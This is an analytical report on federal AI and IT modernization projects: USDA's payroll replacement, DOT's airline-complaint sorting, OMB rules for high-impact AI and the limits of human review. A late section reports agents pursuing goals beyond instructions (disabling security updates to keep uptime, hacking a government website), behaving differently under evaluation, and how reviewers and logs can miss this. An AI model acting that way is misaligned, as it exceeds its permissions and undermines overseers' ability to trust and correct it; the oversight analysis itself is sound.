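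The estimate was rough and relied mainly on the Interior Department, which runs payroll for about a third as many people and expected to spend $200 million on a new system. A 2011 study of the center's own system had estimated about $460 million over five years, or some $615 million in 2023 prices. A vendor had suggested that moving the mainframe system to the cloud would cost a little over $50 million, which the Academy's researchers could not confirm and treated as the bottom of the possible range. The $52.3 million award is close to that figure, which may be a coincidence.

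The project might now cost less for several reasons. AI has made it cheaper to work with old code, and renting commercial software can cost less than building a system from scratch. USDA was already interested in renting in January 2025, when it asked companies for information about a program called NFC Forward. It wanted a partner to supply payroll and personnel software as a service, meaning the vendor runs and updates the software and the customer pays to use it. The department had also budgeted $4.7 million to assess how to modernize the center, so it should know its needs better than it did in 2023.

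On 29 September 2026, a day before the fund listed the project, the center announced that all its applications were running in the cloud after the department moved its data center. Such a move is not much of an advance by itself, because an old program still has the same code in a new data center. The National Finance Center's *Emergency Mainframe Application Expansion* (2026) shows that the mainframe was still in use that spring, when the center had to expand it at short notice.

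The award may also pay for only part of the replacement. The center would then have to get the rest from its customers' fees, the department or Congress, and repay the fund as well. Its customers have pressed it for years to keep fees low, which is one reason the system is in its current condition.

By 2023, the center had tried and failed at least three times to modernize the mainframe system because it lacked a clear plan, good project management or technical expertise. An upgrade to its personnel software that was supposed to take four years had already taken seven.

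### HR 2.0 and the Oracle contract

The price may also be low because a second agency is paying for some of what the new payroll system needs. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal personnel policy, is rebuilding the government's personnel systems under a plan called HR 2.0. The fund says HR 2.0 will be the "foundation" of the new payroll system.

In June 2026, OPM chose the software company Oracle for the work. The contract could last ten years and be worth $395.8 million (Edwards, *Oracle Wins $396M OPM HR IT Modernization Contract*, 2026). OPM plans to merge more than 100 personnel systems into a single platform for 2 million federal employees (Wakeman, *OPM's long-planned HR overhaul moves ahead with $396M award to Oracle*, 2026). At full value over ten years, the contract would cost about $20 per employee a year, which is cheap, but it may not cover much of what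 agencies will spend on moving their data and training their staff.

A personnel system records facts about each employee, such as grade, duty station and health plan. A payroll system uses those facts to calculate pay. When an agency promotes someone, the personnel system stores the new grade and the payroll system applies the higher rate. Building the two together is therefore sensible. If the center designed its new payroll system around today's personnel software, it might have to rebuild many of the connections when its customers moved to Oracle's platform.

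How the two projects will divide the work is less clear. Edwards reported that Oracle's platform will support payroll functions as well as personnel records. If Oracle's software calculates pay, the center may mainly need to configure it, which would help explain the $52.3 million cost. If it only supplies data, the center will have to buy or build a much bigger system. The two agencies should settle this early, because otherwise both may pay for the same feature or each may assume the other is providing it.

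The center now also depends on OPM's timetable. Suppose it is ready to move its first large agency in January 2029, but OPM needs another year to move that agency's personnel records onto the new platform. The center could wait and run the mainframe for another year, with fewer people who understand it. That would cost $20 million to $22 million, about 40% of the whole award. Or it could build a temporary connection to the old personnel system and discard it a year later. Either option is manageable once, but the project's small budget can't cover many such delays.

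OPM has reviewed and endorsed the center's plan, and the two agencies have agreed to coordinate their milestones. This helps, but it doesn't give OPM more staff. Its workforce had shrunk by a third by July 2026, and it was seeking further cuts, as Heckman reported in *OPM shrinks its workforce by a third, seeks further staffing cuts* (2026). In October, OPM's inspector general listed staffing losses among the agency's top management problems for the coming year, according to Federal News Network's *OPM staffing losses are still straining agency operations, watchdog finds* (2026). Oracle's staff can do much of the technical work, but only federal officials can decide what a personnel rule means or persuade a reluctant agency to move.

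The center could reduce the risk by first recording the pay rules, cleaning the data and building a set of test paychecks. It needs to do this work even if Oracle's platform for HR 2.0 is late or OPM drops it.

### NewPay, the fund's earlier attempt

The TMF has funded an effort to replace federal payroll systems before. In February 2019, it awarded GSA $20.7 million for NewPay, one of its largest awards at the time. GSA wanted agencies to rent commercial payroll software instead of maintaining their own. Five months earlier, the government had chosen teams led by Carahsoft and Grant Thornton to supply the software under a purchasing agreement worth up to $2.5 billion, according to Nextgov/FCW's *MGT Act money goes to fix federal payroll* (2019). Such an agreement sets the terms in advance but doesn't oblige agencies to buy anything.

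GSA spent only $7.3 million before the project ended. By then it had configured the software for 65 pay plans and finished testing for 12 of the most common ones, according to the Technology Modernization Fund's *NewPay payroll and work schedule and leave management Software as a Service*. The fund says the resulting tool "demonstrates" how commercial software can apply federal rules. The center kept its mainframe, and the fund doesn't mention any agency that moved its payroll to the new tool.

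The fund gives two reasons for cutting the project back. Nobody knew when agencies would move to GSA's new payroll software, and in 2019 and 2020 Congress did not provide the money to plan and carry out the moves. So the software was probably not the main problem, although GSA had not finished testing most of the pay plans.

NewPay's failure is not apparent from the fund's records, which show no schedule delay, no cost overrun and full repayment. These entries may be accurate, because GSA reduced the project's scope and so needed less money, but a successful payroll project could have the same entries. Better measures of the new project's success are how many people the new system is paying and whether the department has shut down the old one.

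The new project has some advantages over NewPay. The center already runs payroll for the people it wants to move, so it does not have to persuade them to leave another provider. It also has experience adding customers, having taken on payroll for 65,000 employees of the Coast Guard and the Transportation Security Administration soon after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, while working from temporary sites. The new award is also seven times what GSA spent on NewPay.

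Large payroll moves have worked before. In 2002 the government began merging 26 payroll centers into four, and it says this saved more than $1 billion over ten years. This move will be harder because the center's customers will be switching to a system that doesn't exist yet, whereas the earlier agencies joined systems that already worked.

NewPay's main weakness could also return. The center's customers will each need time and money to check their data, retrain their staff and help explain differences in the parallel runs. Some told the National Academy of Public Administration that they would switch providers if they could. The center would be wise to get a date and a budget from each large customer before it builds much. GSA never had either for NewPay. The center also needs a date and a budget from OPM.

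### The November 2026 security breach

In November 2026 the Agriculture Department suffered a security breach. Its cybersecurity staff discovered it and took several systems offline, according to *USDA grapples with security breach as IT staff take multiple systems offline* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 19 November 2026). It was not yet clear who was responsible or whether they had taken any data.

The known damage was in the part of the Agriculture Department that serves farmers. On Monday 16 November, employees there learned of a breach involving mapping, payments and contracting, and that the systems were shut down until further notice, according to ABC News' *USDA hit with cyberattack* (2026). Richard Fordyce, the undersecretary in charge, called it a "cyberthreat", denied that it was a software update, and expected most of the systems to be back within days. The outage was badly timed for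 farmers, because many were selling grain and making loan payments before the end of the year.

None of these reports connects the breach to federal payroll. The center had scheduled payroll runs for 19 and 20 November, in the middle of the outage, and on 24 November it announced the next ones for early December as usual. Its news headlines from those weeks mention no interruption. There is no public evidence that its systems were affected, though this doesn't prove they were untouched.

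The breach still matters for the payroll project because the center relies on the department for much of its security. The department's chief information officer manages the mainframe's infrastructure. An attacker who gets into one part of a department may be able to reach others if they aren't well separated. In 2023, the department's inspector general found several vulnerabilities in the center's applications.

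A new system should be easier to protect than the old one, because its vendor can fix security holes quickly and more people know how it works. But the risk will probably rise during the parallel runs, when two systems will hold the bank details and Social Security numbers of hundreds of thousands of people and the team will be copying data between them. The center can limit the danger by using disguised data for early tests, which it has been able to do since 2022. The final parallel runs need real names, hours and pay, so the department will have to secure both systems until those runs end.

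## The Transportation Department's $3.8 million for sorting airline complaints

The smallest of the four investments adds AI to an existing system. Since August 2025, the Transportation Department's Office of Aviation Consumer Protection has received airline complaints through new software that the fund paid for. The AI is meant to categorize those complaints, find duplicates and help answer requests for public records. Mistakes here will rarely do as much harm as a missed paycheck, but a complaint's category can determine whether the department investigates it.

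### What happens to a complaint

Passengers are supposed to complain to the airline first. According to the Department of Transportation's web page *Air Travel Complaints*, the airline has 30 days to acknowledge a complaint and 60 days to answer it, or 30 days to answer if the complaint is about a disability. Passengers who are still unhappy can fill in the department's online form. The office then sends the complaint to the airline, tells it to reply to the passenger and requires a copy of the reply.

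The office then investigates every complaint about discrimination, including disability discrimination. Staff compare the complaint with the airline's reply, decide whether the airline broke the law and mail the passenger their findings, according to the Department of Transportation's *File a Consumer Complaint*. The office reviews only samples of other complaints, such as those about refunds, delays and lost bags, because it receives too many to investigate them all. A passenger who was refused a refund may therefore hear from the airline but never from the government.

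Analysts also look for patterns, and most of the office's investigations start from consumer complaints, according to the Department of Transportation's *Notice Regarding Investigatory and Enforcement Policies and Procedures* (2026). The office writes to the airline for its side, and can close the case, send a warning letter or negotiate a consent order, which is a public settlement that requires the airline to stop the violation and often includes a fine. The maximum fine for a large airline is generally $75,000 per violation. If the airline won't settle, the office can take the case to an administrative law judge or a federal court.

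### How many complaints there are

The office received 29,080 complaints in the last five months of 2025, or about 190 a day, according to the Department of Transportation's *Air Travel Complaints, Compliments, and Comments Received by DOT* (2026). Very few of them were of the kind that it always investigates:

| Subject | Complaints, August–December 2025 | Share | What the office does |
|---|---|---|---|
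| Disability | 1,375 | 4.7% | Investigates all |
| Other discrimination | 483 | 1.7% | Investigates all |
| Refunds, flight problems, baggage and the rest | 27,222 | 93.6% | Reviews samples |

The Transportation Department received 6,448 airline complaints in May 2026, a pace of about 77,000 a year. Fortune (2024) reported nearly 97,000 for 2023 and about 86,000 for 2022, but the years aren't strictly comparable because the department counted inquiries and opinions together with most complaints from June 2023 until the new system arrived.

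The department's descriptions of this process omit the number of analysts in the office and the number of complaints waiting. The department estimates that an airline needs 15 minutes to record and categorize a disability complaint, according to PolicyRisk's *Airlines Must Still Report Disability Complaints to DOT*. As a rough guess, 77,000 complaints at that speed would take about 19,000 hours a year, the work of nearly ten people. The real figure is probably lower because passengers now choose a category themselves.

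The office took until July 2024 to sort the complaints from 2023, a backlog that The Meeting Magazines attributed mainly to the number of complaints and the old software. The Department of Transportation's *Air Travel Consumer Report* (2026) for June came out in August and included June's complaints. So the department had already cut the delay from more than six months to about two before it received any money for AI.

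### What the first $8 million bought

The fund awarded the department $8,039,855 in September 2023 to replace a complaint system from the 1990s with the Aviation Complaint, Enforcement, and Reporting System (ACERS). Airlines now receive complaints immediately instead of after more than a month, according to the Department of Transportation's *USDOT Modernizes Aviation Consumer Complaint System* (2025). This is the new system's biggest improvement, and it needs no AI. Afar's *A Surprise Win for Fliers’ Rights Follows a Recent Major Setback* reports that passengers can also now log in to check the progress of their complaints.

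Sorting was less successful because passengers often picked the wrong options on the new form, which led the system to attribute complaints to the wrong airlines. The department launched a revised form on 10 February 2026 and asked airlines to email the office about any remaining errors (Sahr, Derco and Myers, 2026, *DOT Provides Update on New Consumer Complaint Form*). Analysts still review complaints and look for trends themselves.

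It is unclear why the department needed new money for the AI. According to the Technology Modernization Fund's *Protecting aviation consumers and streamlining regulated entity interactions through human-centered design*, the fund has transferred the whole first award, but the department has committed only $3.2 million of it. The remaining $4.9 million is more than the new $3.8 million award. The $3.2 million figure may be out of date, or the department may need the rest for other parts of ACERS. If neither is true, the department could perhaps have asked to use the remaining money for the AI instead of borrowing again.

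### Assigning categories

Suppose an airline cancels a passenger's flight and offers a seat the next morning. The passenger misses the second flight because nobody at the airport brings the wheelchair they requested, and the airline refuses to refund the ticket. On the department's form, the passenger chooses "refund" because that is what they want, and mentions the wheelchair only in the fourth paragraph.

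The AI would receive the passenger's account, the category they chose, the flight details and perhaps any attached emails. It should return two categories, refund and disability. If it returns only "refund", the complaint falls into the 94% that the office only samples, and probably nobody will investigate the missing wheelchair. The department's published tables count each complaint once, even if it raises several issues, so staff also need a rule for which column to count this one in.

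Disability and discrimination complaints are rare, so recall matters most, as it does for the environmental reviews. Even at 95% recall, the AI would have missed about 93 of the 1,858 such complaints in late 2025. Wrongly flagging a complaint as one of these is less harmful, but it wastes an analyst's time and makes an airline answer an accusation the passenger didn't make.

Airlines are also harmed when the AI assigns complaints to the wrong company. Twenty misdirected complaints would barely change United's total of 3,926 for those five months, but they would nearly double the total for Contour, a small airline with 25. Airlines can see the complaints the system sends them and object to any that belong to another company. But they have little reason to object when a disability complaint is labeled as a refund dispute, so the office shouldn't rely on their emails to find that kind of mistake.

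### Detecting duplicates

Real duplicates are common in any complaint system. A passenger who gets no answer after a week may submit the form again or send the same complaint by mail. Software can compare names, booking numbers, flights, dates and wording to flag likely duplicates.

But two roommates might be on the same canceled flight, under the same booking number. One writes a complaint about a refused refund, and the other copies it, changing only the name. The airline still owes each of them a refund. If the AI merges the complaints, the second passenger may not get a reply, and the office will count one possible violation instead of two. That matters for enforcement because the office sets fines per violation.

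If the AI misses a real duplicate, the airline looks slightly worse in the published figures and may have to answer the same person twice. Losing someone's complaint is a greater harm, so the safest design would link similar complaints without deleting any. Links would also be useful between complaints that aren't duplicates. If 200 passengers describe the same canceled flight, those are 200 separate complaints, but an analyst would want to see them together.

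### Finding public records

Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can ask a federal agency for its records. A reporter might ask for every 2026 complaint about a particular airline damaging wheelchairs. The AI would search the complaints and the airlines' replies and list likely matches for staff to check. Staff also have to black out names, medical details and other private information before releasing anything.

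A language model can find complaints that a keyword search for "damaged" would miss, such as "my chair came back in two pieces". But if the software first narrows the search to disability complaints, it will miss any that the AI has filed under baggage, and an error in the first task would carry over into the third.

If the search misses records, the reporter gets an incomplete answer and is unlikely to notice. If it returns unrelated records, staff lose time, and the airline may be blamed for another company's mistakes unless someone removes them. The worst error is releasing a passenger's medical history, because the department can't take it back.

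### What "up to" leaves open

The fund expects the office to identify complaint trends up to 80% faster and answer records requests up to 75% faster, Will reported. Both figures are maximums, so the office could meet the first by identifying one trend 80% faster, even if all the others took as long as before.

"80% faster" can also mean either 80% less time or 1.8 times the speed. If an analyst now needs ten days to notice a rise in refund complaints, the first would cut that to two days and the second to about five and a half. The time saved depends too on when timing starts, because software can't find a pattern until enough people have complained, which may take weeks.

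Spotting trends quickly is also of little use if the trends are false. Complaints fell by 41% between August and October 2025, probably in large part because the summer travel season ended. Airlines are hard to compare, too. Frontier had more than three times as many complaints as Southwest in late 2025, although Southwest had scheduled about seven times as many flights in the first half of the year. A system that only counted complaints would rank American, one of the largest airlines, first and understate how unusual Frontier is.

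Whether the AI can save the promised 75% of the time on records requests depends on which tasks take longest. Suppose staff spend ten days searching for records and 30 days checking them, removing private details and waiting for approval. An instant search would cut the 40-day total by 25%. To save 75%, the AI would also have to cut 20 days from the other work.

The department could make both promises testable by publishing a few figures from before the AI goes live:

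- the median time from the first complaints about a problem to an analyst's report on it, and how many of those reports turned out to be false alarms
- the median time to answer a records request, separately for simple and complicated ones, and the share of it spent searching
- how often staff now have to correct a category, an airline's name or a mistaken duplicate

These figures should come from the months after the revised form appeared in February 2026, so that the AI doesn't get credit for earlier improvements.

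The office could also test the AI on old complaints. In October 2024 the office fined American Airlines $50 million for mishandling wheelchairs and failing to help passengers with disabilities. It could give the AI only the complaints received by a certain date and see whether the AI flagged American months before the office's analysts did. Such an early warning would be much better evidence than a percentage. Southwest's collapse over the 2022 holidays would be a poor test because it stranded more than two million people and was obvious without software.

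### Whether faster sorting leads to more enforcement

The fund says that faster trend-spotting will free staff "to focus on holding airlines accountable". This is plausible because the office generally takes enforcement action when it sees a pattern of violations, and well-sorted complaints are good evidence of a pattern. Such evidence may matter more now because a new rule from the Department of Transportation (2026) expressly lets companies enforce procedural protections when the department takes action against them.

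But slow sorting doesn't seem to be what limits enforcement. The office imposed its largest consumer penalty ever, $140 million on Southwest, and its largest disability penalty, the one on American, while it was still using software from the 1990s. With the new system, it had fined no airlines in 2026 by about midyear, according to *A stunning reversal for airline consumer rights*, a column by the consumer advocate Christopher Elliott in the Elliott Report. On one day in June it closed ten formal passenger complaints without taking action, including four refund demands from 2020.

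The department has also forgiven nearly $28 million in earlier fines. It waived the last $11 million Southwest owed because the airline had invested in its operations center, and released American from almost $17 million in return for spending on lifts, tracking software and other equipment. The department can argue that better wheelchair lifts help passengers more than a payment to the Treasury does, which is reasonable if the airline would not have bought the equipment anyway. The argument is less convincing for Frontier, which got credit for improving the notifications in its app. In October, *The rest of the world is protecting air travelers* (Elliott, 2026) still criticized the department for forgiving fines.

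In January 2026 the department proposed to send warning letters first and to consider enforcement action where violations are "widespread, systemic, egregious, or intentional". Elliott treats the policy as already in force. Under this policy, faster sorting would most likely lead to more warning letters, or earlier ones, and not more fines. The department says that working with airlines to prevent violations is more effective than punishing them. If it is right, the AI could still be useful, because an early warning letter might stop a bad practice before it affects thousands of people.

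For some complaints even that is unlikely, however well the AI categorizes them. Refunds were the largest category in May 2026, with 1,881 complaints. But until July 2027 the department won't enforce its refund rules for passengers whose flight gets a new number, as long as the airline rebooks them and the renumbered flight runs without a significant change or delay. The department is also working on a narrower definition of a canceled flight, according to Cozen O'Connor's *DOT Signals Deregulatory Shift for Aviation Consumer Protection* (2026).

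Elliott suggests an annual scorecard of complaints received, cases opened and dismissed, and penalties assessed and collected. Adding warning letters and money returned to passengers would make it a fairly good measure of whether the time saved on sorting goes into enforcement.

One of Elliott's readers warned that when complaints achieve nothing, people stop filing them, and the government can then treat the lower numbers as proof that the problem has gone away. Software that looks for trends could make the same mistake. The department can check for this, at least with disability complaints, because airlines must report each year how many they received. They counted 49,082 for 2023, roughly 15 times as many as the department now receives in a year. If complaints to the department fall while the airlines' own totals keep rising, passengers have probably given up on the department.

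## Human review of automated decisions

The fund promises human review for two of its four new projects. At the State Department, a person will check each decision the AI makes, and the department will follow "minimum risk management practices". At the Transportation Department, a person will review each automated decision about a complaint. Will did not report a similar promise for either Agriculture Department project. Agriculture officials must still sign a finding for many environmental reviews, but 39 kinds of project on the department's list need no written record.

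The Technology Modernization Fund doesn't seem to require promises of human review. Its July call for AI projects asked for "agile and future-ready governance and guardrails" but didn't mention human review.

It is also unclear what State will count as a decision. An agent arranging a diplomat's move might take 36 steps. Reviewing each step would stop the agent 36 times, but a person who reviews only the result may find that the agent has already written to the school and booked the movers.

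### When a person looks

The word "review" can describe very different arrangements, and the agent that files leave slips could work under any of them.

When a reviewer must approve an action beforehand, the agent fills in the form and leaves it for the reviewer to submit. This can prevent harm, but it delays the work until the reviewer acts.

In after-the-fact review, a person reads the record once the agent has submitted the form. This is fine for a leave slip, which the employee can withdraw, but the agency must keep the agent's logs long enough for someone to check them. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (August 2026) explains how to decide whether AI inputs, outputs and audit trails count as federal records.

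With sampling, a person checks perhaps one form in 20. The department learns how often the agent makes mistakes but leaves most of them uncorrected.

Finally, the agent can work alone until an alarm alerts a person to a likely error, such as requesting 50 days of leave instead of five. This takes the least staff time but misses errors that look normal, such as requesting five days in a week with a public holiday.

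The State and Transportation departments have promised that a person will review every decision, so reviewing only a sample, or only the decisions that trigger an alarm, won't be enough. They could keep the promise by having staff approve each decision beforehand or check it afterwards, but only approval beforehand can stop an email from being sent.

### OMB's rules for high-impact AI

The phrase "minimum risk management practices" comes from OMB's rules on agencies' use of AI. Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memorandum from OMB's director, replaced the rules of the previous administration. Agencies must follow the practices only for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on:

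- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources, including sensitive or classified information

Whether AI counts as high-impact depends largely on whether its output is a "principal basis" for a decision. If a loan officer reads the whole file and glances at an AI summary, the summary is probably not a principal basis. If the officer approves whatever the AI recommends, the recommendation clearly is. The officer's signature doesn't rule out high-impact status, because under the memorandum AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

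OMB also lists 15 categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact. An official who thinks a use in one of them doesn't meet the definition must tell the agency's chief AI officer in writing, and the agency must publish a summary of the reasons.

Agencies can read the test narrowly. For example, the list includes pre-employment screening, but in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management advised that AI used to help evaluate applicants probably doesn't need the stricter treatment, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

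For a high-impact use, an agency must:

- test the AI before deployment and plan how to reduce its risks
- write an impact assessment, have someone outside the development team review it, and have an official sign to accept the risk
- monitor the AI's performance, with periodic human review where feasible
- train the people who operate it
- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
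- give people affected by its decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate
- let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate

None of these practices requires a person to review every decision, so State's promise of review is stricter than the rules. But it doesn't replace them, because a department could have someone click "approve" on every case without ever having tested the software. The practices are mandatory only for high-impact AI, so State either considers some of its agents high-impact or has volunteered to follow them.

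Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they were following the practices, and must stop any high-impact use that doesn't comply. One exception covers small, short pilots that the agency's chief AI officer has certified and that let people opt out where possible. The State Department's AI agents might qualify in their first months, but the department would then have to follow the practices voluntarily to keep its promise.

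The chief AI officer can also waive a practice if following it would increase the overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, recertify it every year and publish a summary. This arrangement is awkward because the officer's job also includes promoting AI, though publication should discourage the most poorly justified waivers.

### Advice on agents

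The memorandum covers fully autonomous systems but has no separate rules for agents. The Office of Management and Budget had issued 15 numbered memoranda for fiscal year 2026 by the end of June, and none has AI agents in its title.

In May, cybersecurity agencies in five countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and National Security Agency, gave more specific advice. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), they recommend using agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never giving them broad access. They want a person to approve actions that are high-impact or hard to reverse, such as deleting critical records, according to TechInformed, a technology news site. They also tell operators to monitor everything an agent does, including its use of other software.

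This is advice, so State can ignore it, and probably will to some extent. StateChat is authorized to handle sensitive but unclassified material, and an agent that reads embassy reports for a policy team would be of little use if it couldn't handle such material. The advice fits the leave slip much better.

### Which projects are probably high-impact

Neither OMB nor the fund appears to have published an answer for these four projects. On the memorandum's wording, the likely answers are:

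| Project | High-impact? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| State's agents | Some of them | They may control access to sensitive files or translate documents on which officials base decisions |
| Environmental reviews | Probably | The AI's answer can decide how soon a farmer gets a loan |
| Payroll | Probably not, if fixed rules calculate the pay | Software that follows only human-written rules isn't AI under the memorandum |
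| Airline complaints | Partly | Sorting can decide whether the department investigates discrimination |

**State.** An agent that files a leave slip carries out an employee's request and exercises very little judgment. One that resets passwords can give an impostor access to sensitive files. OMB also presumes that AI is high-impact when it is used for translation that directly informs an agency decision, or for risk assessments of foreigners who want to enter the country. A consular officer who builds an agent to summarize visa applications could create a high-impact use in an afternoon, perhaps without realizing it, so the department will need a way to detect such uses.

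**Environmental reviews.** The presumed categories cover decisions on requests for critical federal benefits, including loans. A loan has to wait for its environmental review, though the department could argue that the review isn't itself a loan decision. RFD News' *USDA Finalizes NEPA Rule to Speed Project Approvals* reports that faster reviews have let loans and infrastructure projects move forward sooner. An AI that clears most fast-track applications almost instantly is hard to describe as anything but a principal basis for the result.

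However, OMB's test is an odd fit for this project because it covers a farmer's access to credit but not damage to the environment. If the AI wrongly delays a pond, the mistake clearly counts, but if it wrongly clears one that ruins a wetland, the mistake counts only if it also harms something the test covers, such as a town's drinking water. A department that tested only for what OMB requires might therefore test for the less serious error.

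OMB presumes that AI used to decide federal pay is high-impact, so an AI that calculated paychecks would almost certainly qualify. Software that only applies ordinary payroll rules falls outside OMB's definition of AI. AI that only helps programmers read old code doesn't decide anyone's pay, but an AI that could withhold a suspicious paycheck on its own would be high-impact, because the employee might then miss a rent payment.

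The Department of Transportation already sends each complaint to the airline in real time, so most passengers should get a reply whatever category the AI chooses. But filing a complaint about a missing wheelchair under refunds amounts to a decision not to investigate a possible civil rights violation. OMB recognizes that this kind of risk can arise even when an AI "silently declines to take an action". The department would be wise to treat at least the sorting of possible civil rights complaints as high-impact.

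### How many mistakes get past a reviewer

Human review reduces errors, but by less than people tend to assume. Here is a hypothetical example in which the AI errs in 5% of 1,000 cases and reviewers catch 60% of its errors:

| | Result |
|---|---|
| Errors the AI makes | 50 |
| Errors reviewers catch | 30 |
| Errors that remain | 20, or 2% of all cases |
| Review time at ten minutes a case | about 167 hours |

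The department would spend about five and a half hours of staff time for each error it caught. That is worthwhile for an error that would have led to the draining of a wetland, but not for a misspelled airline name.

The example also assumes that reviewers never overrule the AI when it is right. If they wrongly changed 1% of the 950 correct answers, they would add nine or ten new errors, and nearly 3% of all cases would end up wrong. If they wrongly changed a little over 3% of the correct answers, they would add as many errors as they removed, and the department's 167 hours of review would not lower the error rate.

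The same ten minutes a case would mean very different workloads across the projects:

| Project | Cases a year | Hours of review | Full-time employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline complaints | 77,000 | about 12,800 | 6 |
| Environmental reviews | 180,000 (an assumption) | 30,000 | 15 |
| Payroll | 15.7 million paychecks | about 2.6 million | 1,300 |

There is no published number of automated decisions for the State Department. At ten minutes each, 600,000 reviews a year would take 100,000 hours, as much time as the fund expects the agents to save. It is unclear whether the fund has already subtracted review time from its estimate.

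Reviewing all 180,000 applications would take less than 2% of the 1.8 million hours that the fund expects the environmental platform to save. So if the department doesn't have time to review them, either the saving is much smaller than expected or the employees whose time it would free have already left.

### What experiments show about reviewers

The 60% in the example is only an assumption, and reviewers can do much worse. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit. Some had a computer aid that usually alerted them when they needed to respond. When the aid failed to flag an event that the instruments showed, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had never had one.

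Experience makes reviewers less likely to follow wrong automated suggestions, but it doesn't eliminate the problem. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists chose the right category about 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

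Better AI can make the reviewer's job harder, because people are more likely to miss errors when errors are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in pictures that resembled airport baggage scans. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one in 100 did. Similarly, a reviewer who has approved 200 correct leave slips in a row probably won't read the next one very carefully.

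A more accurate AI can leave fewer errors overall even if bored reviewers catch a smaller share of them. If the AI's error rate fell from 5% to 1%, and reviewers then caught only 40% of errors instead of 60%, the share of cases that still went wrong would fall from 2% to 0.6%. But a department that assumed reviewers still caught 60% would expect 0.4%, and so would underestimate its remaining errors by a third.

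None of these experiments involved federal employees checking a language model's work, and paperwork may be easier or harder to check than a mammogram. The departments could test their own reviewers fairly easily by including a few cases with known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch. Transportation could also have analysts categorize some complaints before they see the AI's answer, because an analyst who has already seen the label "refund" may not look for a wheelchair problem in the same complaint.

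### Agents that do more than they were asked

Agents also pose a problem for reviewers because they can pursue their goals in ways nobody asked for and their operators would never accept. The cybersecurity agencies give the example of an agent told to maximize a system's uptime that disables security updates because they require restarts. The agencies also warn that agents may behave differently when they appear to be under evaluation, so good behavior in a test doesn't guarantee good behavior in actual use.

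The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) linked an incident it discussed on 11 August to these risks, and recommended that a person review, approve and monitor agents' actions. In September, Nextgov/FCW reported that OpenAI agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and tried to hack an Education Department website. These were a developer's advanced models, and an office agent that files leave slips should have far fewer opportunities to do harm. Still, an agency can't assume that an agent will stay within its instructions just because they are clear.

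Approving each proposed action doesn't fully solve this, because the reviewer sees only what the agent submits. If the agent can also reach another system without approval, the reviewer may never learn what it does there. The department therefore needs limits on what the agent can reach and logs that the agent can't edit. The cybersecurity agencies also recommend comparing agents' own reports with system logs, using several independent monitoring systems.

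### Rojas and Phogat

Rudolf Rojas, the Agriculture Department's security lead, thinks agencies can no longer keep a person in the loop. "We just don't have the resources anymore", he said at a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026, Will reported. Rojas would let agents "do the work, and then report back to us".

Rojas said that agents should have minimal privileges, and that an agency should let them run without a person only if it manages risk well, has analyzed its networks and has a strong buffer between its internal systems and the outside world. The Agriculture Department would then monitor its networks and tools continuously. Rojas believes the department has the necessary buffer. Less than four weeks later, a security breach led the department to take several systems offline. Nobody has publicly connected the breach to AI or explained how the attackers got in, but it is a reason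 to be more cautious about relying on the department's defenses.

Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser to the chief information officer at Customs and Border Protection, wants people to stay involved in automated decisions because they remain responsible for them. Phogat compares this to giving a gun to a child, where the giver is "still responsible for the consequences". Phogat also thinks AI threatens security measures that people have long considered extremely safe. If that is right, Rojas's conditions are hard to meet, because they depend on such measures.

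Rojas and Phogat were speaking about AI in general, and their positions are closer than they sound. Rojas accepts that unsupervised agents need strict limits, and Phogat didn't claim that a person must approve every leave request. They disagree about whether technical controls can replace human judgment when there are too few people to provide it.

The State Department has faced the same shortage before. It reviews old diplomatic cables before they become public, and any cables it doesn't review in time are automatically declassified by law. The State Department (2024) concluded that the growing number of cables had made purely human review "unsustainable". It trained software on reviewers' past decisions, starting with a three-month pilot on cables from 1995 to 1997 that people had already reviewed. Graviss (2023), then the department's chief data and AI officer, told the Senate that the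 software worked under human oversight, that its error rate was improving and that the department could now review every cable by the deadline.

This supports Rojas up to a point. Software with some oversight can be safer than a rule that nobody has the staff to follow. But State had years of human decisions to test the software against, and it began with one uniform type of document. Its new agents will do many different jobs, some of which may have no such record.

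### What each project needs

The environmental platform is the hardest test for Rojas's approach. Minimal privileges would stop its AI from opening payroll files, and continuous monitoring might reveal an intruder. Neither would reveal that the AI had misjudged a pond's effect on a wetland, because clearing applications is its authorized job and a mistaken clearance would look like normal work.

Phogat's approach is also hard to apply to the platform. The fund expects the platform to process about 78% of fast-track applications in "near real time", which is too fast for a person to read a soil survey. An official who signs hundreds of instant findings a day is formally responsible for them without having meaningfully reviewed them.

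The department could avoid the choice by separating the AI's answer from the permission to start work. The platform would answer at once but hold each cleared application for one working day. Officials would read every application that needs a signed finding or is close to a mapped wetland, and a random 5% of the rest. If the rest made up 600 of every 1,000 applications, the random checks on those 600 would take five hours. A farmer who once waited weeks would hardly notice the extra day. But the department might drop the delay to meet the 78% forecast.

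Rojas is right that nobody can review everything in payroll. Spending ten minutes on each paycheck would take about 1,300 full-time employees. People don't need to review every paycheck as long as fixed rules calculate the pay and programmers have tested those rules. Flagging unusual amounts makes much more sense. Every employee also checks their own paycheck at no extra cost.

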